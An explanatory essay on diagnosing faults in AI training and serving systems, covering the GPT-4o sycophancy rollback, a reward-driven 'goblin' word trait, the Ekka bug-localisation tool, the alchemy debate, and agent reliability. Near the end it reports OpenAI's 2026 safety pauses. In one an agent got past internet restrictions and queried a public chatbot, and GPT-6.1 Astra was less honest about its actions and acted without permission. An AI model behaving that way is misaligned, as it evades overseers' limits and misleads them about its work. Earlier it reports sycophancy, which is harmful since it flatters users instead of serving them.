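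On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback leaves little doubt that the update caused the behaviour, but it reversed every part of the update at once, so it could not show which part was responsible. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, it gave an early assessment that each change "may have played a part" when combined. Neither account reports a test that separates the effects of the individual changes.

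OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a later trait further. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Engineers eventually noticed that the mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as other users.

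OpenAI then compared answers produced in training for the same task, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The words also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it. They likely spread in part because developers reused the model's answers as training examples, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" in the training data for GPT-5.5.

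This evidence is stronger than in the sycophancy case because it identifies a specific reward and the direction of its effect. It is still mostly correlational, since OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only that reward removed. The company removed the reward and filtered the training examples, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool to discourage the mentions.

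### Comparing serving software with a reference

Outside the large companies, many people run models with open-source serving programs, whose bug reports are public. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 silent errors from two of these programs, vLLM and SGLang, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with answers that still looked plausible. The causes were spread widely:

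| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Logic of the serving program | 30.6% |
| Implementation or configuration of the model | 25.5% |
| Low-level kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

These shares match 98 labels rather than 70 bugs, so some bugs probably counted under more than one cause.

In more than 60% of cases, developers switched settings on and off or wrote a minimal program that reproduced the error. In about half, they compared the output with another program's. They also inspected activations and searched through past versions for the change that introduced the fault. One bug in vLLM cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. vLLM had limited attention to nearby words in every layer, when it should have done so only in some.

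The tool Ekka automates the comparison with a trusted program, much as TTrace does for training code. A language model first matches the parts of the two programs, which may have different names or combine several steps into one. It then writes code to put their activations into the same format. For each part, Ekka computes

$$\mathcal R = \frac{\|X_T - Y_R\|}{\|X_R - Y_R\| + \epsilon}$$

where $X_T$ is the output of the program under test, $X_R$ the output of the trusted program at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ the trusted program's output at full precision. A ratio near 1 means that the tested program is no further from the exact answer than ordinary rounding would put it. In correct programs, 99% of ratios were below about 1.4. The faulty parts had ratios from 3 to over 1,000, with 17 for the attention step in the Gemma bug. Ekka looks for the first part after which the ratio stays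 above 1.5, because a real fault distorts everything downstream while a formatting mistake usually produces a single outlier.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 bugs, counting an attempt as successful if the faulty part was among its top three suspects. Ekka succeeded 80% of the time with a single attempt and 88% with five. On a subset of nine bugs, its single attempts succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% for two general programming agents that used the same language model. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four unresolved bugs, all confirmed by developers, although one of the four is also among the 17 test bugs.

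Only 36 of the original 70 bugs came from the model code or kernels, where Ekka looks for faults. The test set contains 12 of those and five later bugs. The researchers left out the other 24 because they were hard to reproduce, for example when the model was too large for the available hardware. They acknowledge that Ekka is less suited to faults in scheduling or concurrency. It would have been little help with Anthropic's routing or caching bugs, where the network computed the right result for the wrong server or the wrong text. The approximate top-k bug would also have been difficult, because its behavior changed when debugging tools were on, and recording activations could have changed it too.

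### A procedure for finding the cause

An investigation should start by reproducing the reported problem with the public version of the product. Engineers need the complete request, including the system prompt, conversation, effort setting, sampler settings, software version and type of server, and should run it many times. If the only symptom is a lower average score, they need a large test. They would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out.

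Next, engineers should undo recent changes one at a time. If the drop is harming users, it makes sense to roll back all the changes at once and continue the search on a private copy. Undoing single changes can mislead when either of two faults is enough to spoil an answer, because fixing only one brings no improvement and makes it look harmless. Adding each change alone to a version that works well reveals both faults. But that test misses changes that do harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspects of its GPT-4o update, whereas undoing single changes can reveal them. Engineers therefore need to run both tests or, if they have three suspected changes, test all eight combinations.

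Comparing the system with a reference narrows the search further. For a suspected numerical fault, the reference is a trusted implementation given the same weights and input. For a fault in the product, the reference can be the text the model should have received. A check that reasoning stays in the conversation after the first deletion would have exposed Anthropic's caching bug without measuring answer quality, just as invariant checks catch errors in training code.

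Finally, engineers should put the suspected fault back into the repaired system and see whether the symptom returns. Improvement after a repair isn't enough to confirm the diagnosis. The December workaround made the missing token reappear while a second fault remained. Anthropic's tests of single prompt lines come close to this standard, since they compare results with and without the line. For GPT-4o, the equivalent would be to repeat the training from the same starting weights with and without the thumbs-up reward, and measure sycophancy in both versions.

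## Weighing faster progress against reliability

Confirming a cause can require repeating a training run, which takes time and computing power that a company could use for its next model. Researchers argued publicly about this tradeoff in December 2017, after Ali Rahimi gave a talk comparing machine learning to alchemy.

### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi, then at Google, granted that alchemy had worked up to a point. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) recounts that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, but also held theories that scientists later had to dismantle. Rahimi was worried because people were starting to use machine learning in healthcare and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

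Many listeners took this as a demand for more theory. Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht clarified in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they mainly meant rigour in the form of controlled experiments on simple systems, like those physicists run. They wanted researchers to put more effort into justifying their methods, but were not asking the field to innovate more slowly.

The best argument from critics of empirical tuning is that it makes components depend on each other. Practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual optimizers can train it. An optimizer that lowers the training error faster can then do worse on new data because the design was selected to suit the old optimizer. This dependence makes it harder for engineers to replace one part without rethinking the rest. It would also explain why a component can pass every trial in one codebase and fail in another.

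The addendum withdrew one of the talk's examples. Rahimi had described a model that stopped training after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and had presented this as a sign that gradient descent is fragile. A colleague then found that the new rounding turned Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 into 1. Then $v$ stays at zero and its correction divides by $1 - 1^t = 0$. Two experts had blamed the algorithm for a software bug, which supports their call for better diagnosis. But the colleague found the cause within about a week, without new theory of deep learning.

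In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the alchemy comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices almost always come before the theory that explains them. Telescopes preceded the theory of optics, and steam engines preceded thermodynamics. Theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance, so a field that waits for theory may never get it. His example from machine learning was that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks had no guarantee of convergence, despite ample evidence that they worked.

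In the exchange that followed, LeCun agreed that simple theorems are good but doubted there would be any specific to neural networks. Synced quotes a comparison with the three-body problem in physics, which no general formula solves, though physicists can still predict the motion by simulation. Engineers can likewise find out what a recipe does by running it, but for a large model that means paying for the whole run.

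The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Rahimi and Recht admired the results of batch normalisation, though Rahimi forgot to say so on stage, and they did not propose giving it up. LeCun's history is a strong argument against rejecting a method for lack of a proof, but not against running controlled experiments. It also leaves out how often the early devices failed and the consequences of those failures. The remaining disagreement is about who should explain why the methods work, and LeCun said Rahimi should "fix it" by working on the theory.

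### Why explanations are in short supply

Researchers have more to gain from a new method than from an explanation of an old one. *Show Your Work* (2019) points out that some reported improvements come only from more intensive tuning, and that several re-examinations had found competing methods about equally good. It joins Lipton and Steinhardt, and Sculley and colleagues, in calling for more rigorous practice, and proposes that researchers report more than a single score.

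Picking the best of several noisy results also overstates how good it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. If someone tests 19 useless changes and the scores are normally distributed, the best score will on average be 1.84 standard deviations above the true mean. With the standard deviation that Zhao and colleagues measured for their 1.2B baseline, that is an apparent gain of 0.4 percentage points. Rerunning the winning change would usually shrink the gain, so an author who wants to publish it has little reason to rerun the test.

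*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* lists ruling out alternative hypotheses as one mark of a useful paper. Such tests use the researchers' compute and may weaken their own claim, while everyone else benefits from the answer. For example, a team that explains a loss spike has to run all the experiments, but its competitors can read the result for free. Telling critics to run the tests themselves doesn't change this incentive.

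Weak evidence can slow progress too. When optimizer papers claimed twofold speedups over a poorly tuned AdamW, each team that tried one of the new optimizers had to use its own compute to learn that the gain was smaller.

### What would settle the argument

The dispute mixes up three claims: that understanding components costs time, that unexplained components fail more often, and that their failures cost more to repair. A short calculation shows why it helps to separate them. Let $E$ be the cost of explaining a component, $p$ the chance that it fails in a run and $R$ the cost of the repair, with subscripts for unexplained and explained. Over $n$ runs, the explanation pays for itself if

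$$E < n\,(p_{\text{un}} R_{\text{un}} - p_{\text{ex}} R_{\text{ex}}).$$

Suppose a component fails in 10% of runs with or without an explanation, but a repair takes the equivalent of 30% of a run without an explanation and 5% with one. The explanation then saves 25% of a run per failure, or an average of 2.5% per run. If obtaining it takes 10% of a run, it breaks even after four runs on average, even though it prevents no failures.

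An experiment could measure how much the work of understanding components slows progress by giving two teams the same compute, requiring one to spend a tenth of it on ablations and repeated seeds, and comparing their models after a year. Nobody seems to have done this. The effort needed is known to vary greatly between tasks. Repeating a promising result with a few more seeds takes little compute compared with one large run, but explaining why a component works can be much harder, and researchers still disagree about why batch normalisation works.

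To test whether unexplained components fail more often, independent judges would have to rate the evidence for each component's explanation, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predict which components keep working when the scale or codebase changes. The ratings have to come first because people tend to look for explanations of components that have already succeeded. The comparison should also match components by age, since older ones have had more repairs. A full theory may matter less than knowing a component's limits. For example, even without a full theory of batch normalisation, engineers can predict that it will fail with small batches.

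Evidence on repair time would come from measuring how long it takes to get from the first symptom to a confirmed cause, across many incidents in systems of similar size. The recorded cases are mixed. Operators worked around loss spikes for years without knowing the cause, but simple coding errors in BLOOM's training and in Claude Code also took more than a week to find. Large systems with many interacting parts can take a long time to repair even when every part is well understood.

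Speed and reliability don't always conflict. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Early use gave OpenAI evidence it might not have gained by waiting longer. The method depended on keeping the trial small and being willing to stop it.

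### Whether stable training follows from capability

If more capable systems also became more reliable, the trade-off between speed and reliability would matter less with each generation. But reliability can refer to either training or the finished model's behaviour. Training is reliable if a recipe reaches about the same result despite disturbances, and a model's behaviour is reliable if it handles the same task equally well each time. Smooth training doesn't guarantee a dependable model, which can also come from a run with dozens of restarts.

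Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* that training stability varies independently of final performance. They disturbed runs partway through, for example by briefly raising the learning rate or adding noise to the weights, and checked whether performance recovered. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a single spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3, two algorithms with comparable scores before the disturbance, kept learning.

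In this test, the fragile algorithm could not be identified from its score. Showing that score and stability are independent would require testing many algorithms on many tasks and finding little correlation between the two. The same change in learning rate may also be a larger disturbance for one algorithm than for another.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters, but they cite problems in training GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA to argue that performance and stability are separate. Those incidents show that strong models can come out of troubled runs, but not that weaker models train more smoothly. They also claim that models can become more fragile as performance improves, yet in their main results the gradients of disturbed models changed in much the same way at every size.

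Zhang and colleagues also report that a combined measure of gradients, losses and optimizer statistics drifts before performance collapses. They found this by looking back at finished runs and don't claim to predict failures. They injected the disturbances themselves, so it is unsurprising that the gradients changed before the score did. Among three disturbances in their summary, the largest drift by far came from distorting the gradient. But training is listed as recovering from that disturbance after 113 steps, so it doesn't count as a collapse, which they define as a failure to recover. It is therefore unclear whether the measure can distinguish a collapse from a severe but temporary shock.

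### Whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate

The best measurements of reliable behaviour come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *agents*, which are programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks. The two benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran every task five times and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

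One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. For each task, this value is 1 if every attempt ended the same way and 0 if half of them succeeded.

Two agents can both be 80% accurate but differ in consistency. One always solves the same four tasks out of five and fails the fifth, so its consistency score is 1. The other succeeds on each task in four out of five attempts, so its score is 0.36. Users can learn which tasks to avoid giving the first agent, but the second may fail on any task.

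Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The parts of reliability also developed differently:

| Aspect | Result in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Still low |
| Stated confidence matches success rate | Clearly better |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | Better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
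| Tolerance of reworded instructions | Modestly better, varies by model |
| Tolerance of tool failures and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Rule violations in customer service | Markedly fewer |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

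They describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this can't be true when accuracy is close to 100%. For an agent with average accuracy $a$, outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that almost never fails must also be consistent, so the gap could close on these benchmarks as scores approach 100%, though it could remain on harder tasks, where accuracy is lower.

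The tests cover two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks made agents look better calibrated, since confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5. Among the models tested, more capable ones were better calibrated and committed fewer violations, but were little more consistent. The study did not examine how stable the models' training was.

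### Automated recipe search

AI agents can now propose and test changes to training recipes on their own, which could produce tuned components much faster than people can explain them. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a popular example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. A coding agent repeatedly edits one file, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared.

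A loop like this can easily accumulate changes that do nothing. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes and keeps one whenever its score beats the best so far. If the scores vary only by chance, the agent will keep about four of them, and the recorded loss will fall each time. Rerunning each apparent improvement with new seeds would remove most of these false discoveries.

Results with small models can be strong. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that its agent beat human experts on nanochat, a single-GPU benchmark, and kept improving over a week of computing. By stopping unpromising experiments early, the agent used its trials up to 2.4 times more efficiently. The paper also claims to prove that the search converges to the lowest loss it can reach, but this guarantee covers only the configurations and benchmark in the search.

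Neither result shows that the gains carry over to large models. Five-minute runs favour changes that speed up text processing or early learning. In experiments, short trials were a poor guide to learning-rate schedules, and small models were a poor guide to how transformer changes rank in larger ones. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) addresses this problem by training agents to use low-compute experiments to configure high-compute ones.

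Some evidence suggests that agents' discoveries can be reused for other goals. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) set agents nine goals for making language models more efficient. Discoveries made for one goal could serve as starting points for another, and a program that combined selected ideas improved model quality. These results concern transfer between goals, not between model sizes. The paper also warns that small differences in noisy speed measurements need careful interpretation.

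Automated search could also supply explanations, because it makes ablations easy to run. If an agent has adopted 20 changes, removing each one separately takes 20 runs, or 100 minutes at five minutes per run. Removing every pair takes 190 runs, or about 16 hours, and would reveal many of the interactions. Testing all combinations would take about ten years on one machine. Rewarding an agent only for lowering the loss gives it no incentive to run these tests, so someone has to request them.

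*Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for automating post-training, notes that published reports usually give the final recipe but leave out the search that led to it. In this system, an agent chooses the experiments, and separate software runs and measures every one. If the operators publish the full log, readers can see how many attempts failed and correct for the winner's curse.

Prediction can also help, even without explanation. *Large Discovery Models* adds a statistical model that guides the search, and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains research agents on feedback from a model that predicts how experiments will turn out. Both aim to use fewer real training runs. A predictor that correctly forecast divergence at a larger scale would be valuable to engineers even if nobody knew how it worked. But an agent trained on a predictor's feedback may find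 changes that the predictor overrates, so engineers need to check the predictions against real runs, especially outside the range of the predictor's training data.

### How OpenAI slowed its own training

In 2026, OpenAI accepted delays for the sake of safety. It cited dangerous capabilities, weak containment and misaligned behaviour, so the delays aren't evidence that poorly understood optimizers or normalisation layers had failed.

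OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Its two main reasons were an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to test its research systems against attack and extend its monitoring. The new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the security work but didn't give a total.

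A second pause followed in September, after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Days later, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, treats this decision as separate from the pause. In internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it carried out tasks without asking permission. The Journal doesn't identify which part of the training made the newer version less reliable in these respects. OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model with further reinforcement learning.

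On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company calls full safety cases a "north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

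According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the procedure has someone from another team look for holes in the argument and write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the root cause with targeted ablations or by resampling the model's answers, and publish their findings. Such ablations and resampling are controlled experiments of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for, applied to misbehaviour.

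A safety case for training can't rest on past successes alone. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a serious incident is below 10% per run, a developer would need 29 comparable runs in a row without one. Each frontier run trains a new and usually more capable model, so the earlier record may not apply. The safety case must therefore also draw on knowledge of why the safeguards work and when they would stop working.

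A heading in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* of October 23 indicates that the company has since resumed frontier training. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases into its process and was treating frontier training without live internet access as the responsible approach. It acknowledged that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't measure how much risk the delays removed.

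A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic also delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch.

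The proposed standards would make the pace of AI development depend on how well developers understand their systems. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that on November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which also calls for limits on how far AI systems surpass people.

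The limits would be based partly on perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Models with similar loss can also have very different task scores, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested Sigmoid Attention. A perplexity limit would therefore need direct tests of capability alongside it, and OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations.
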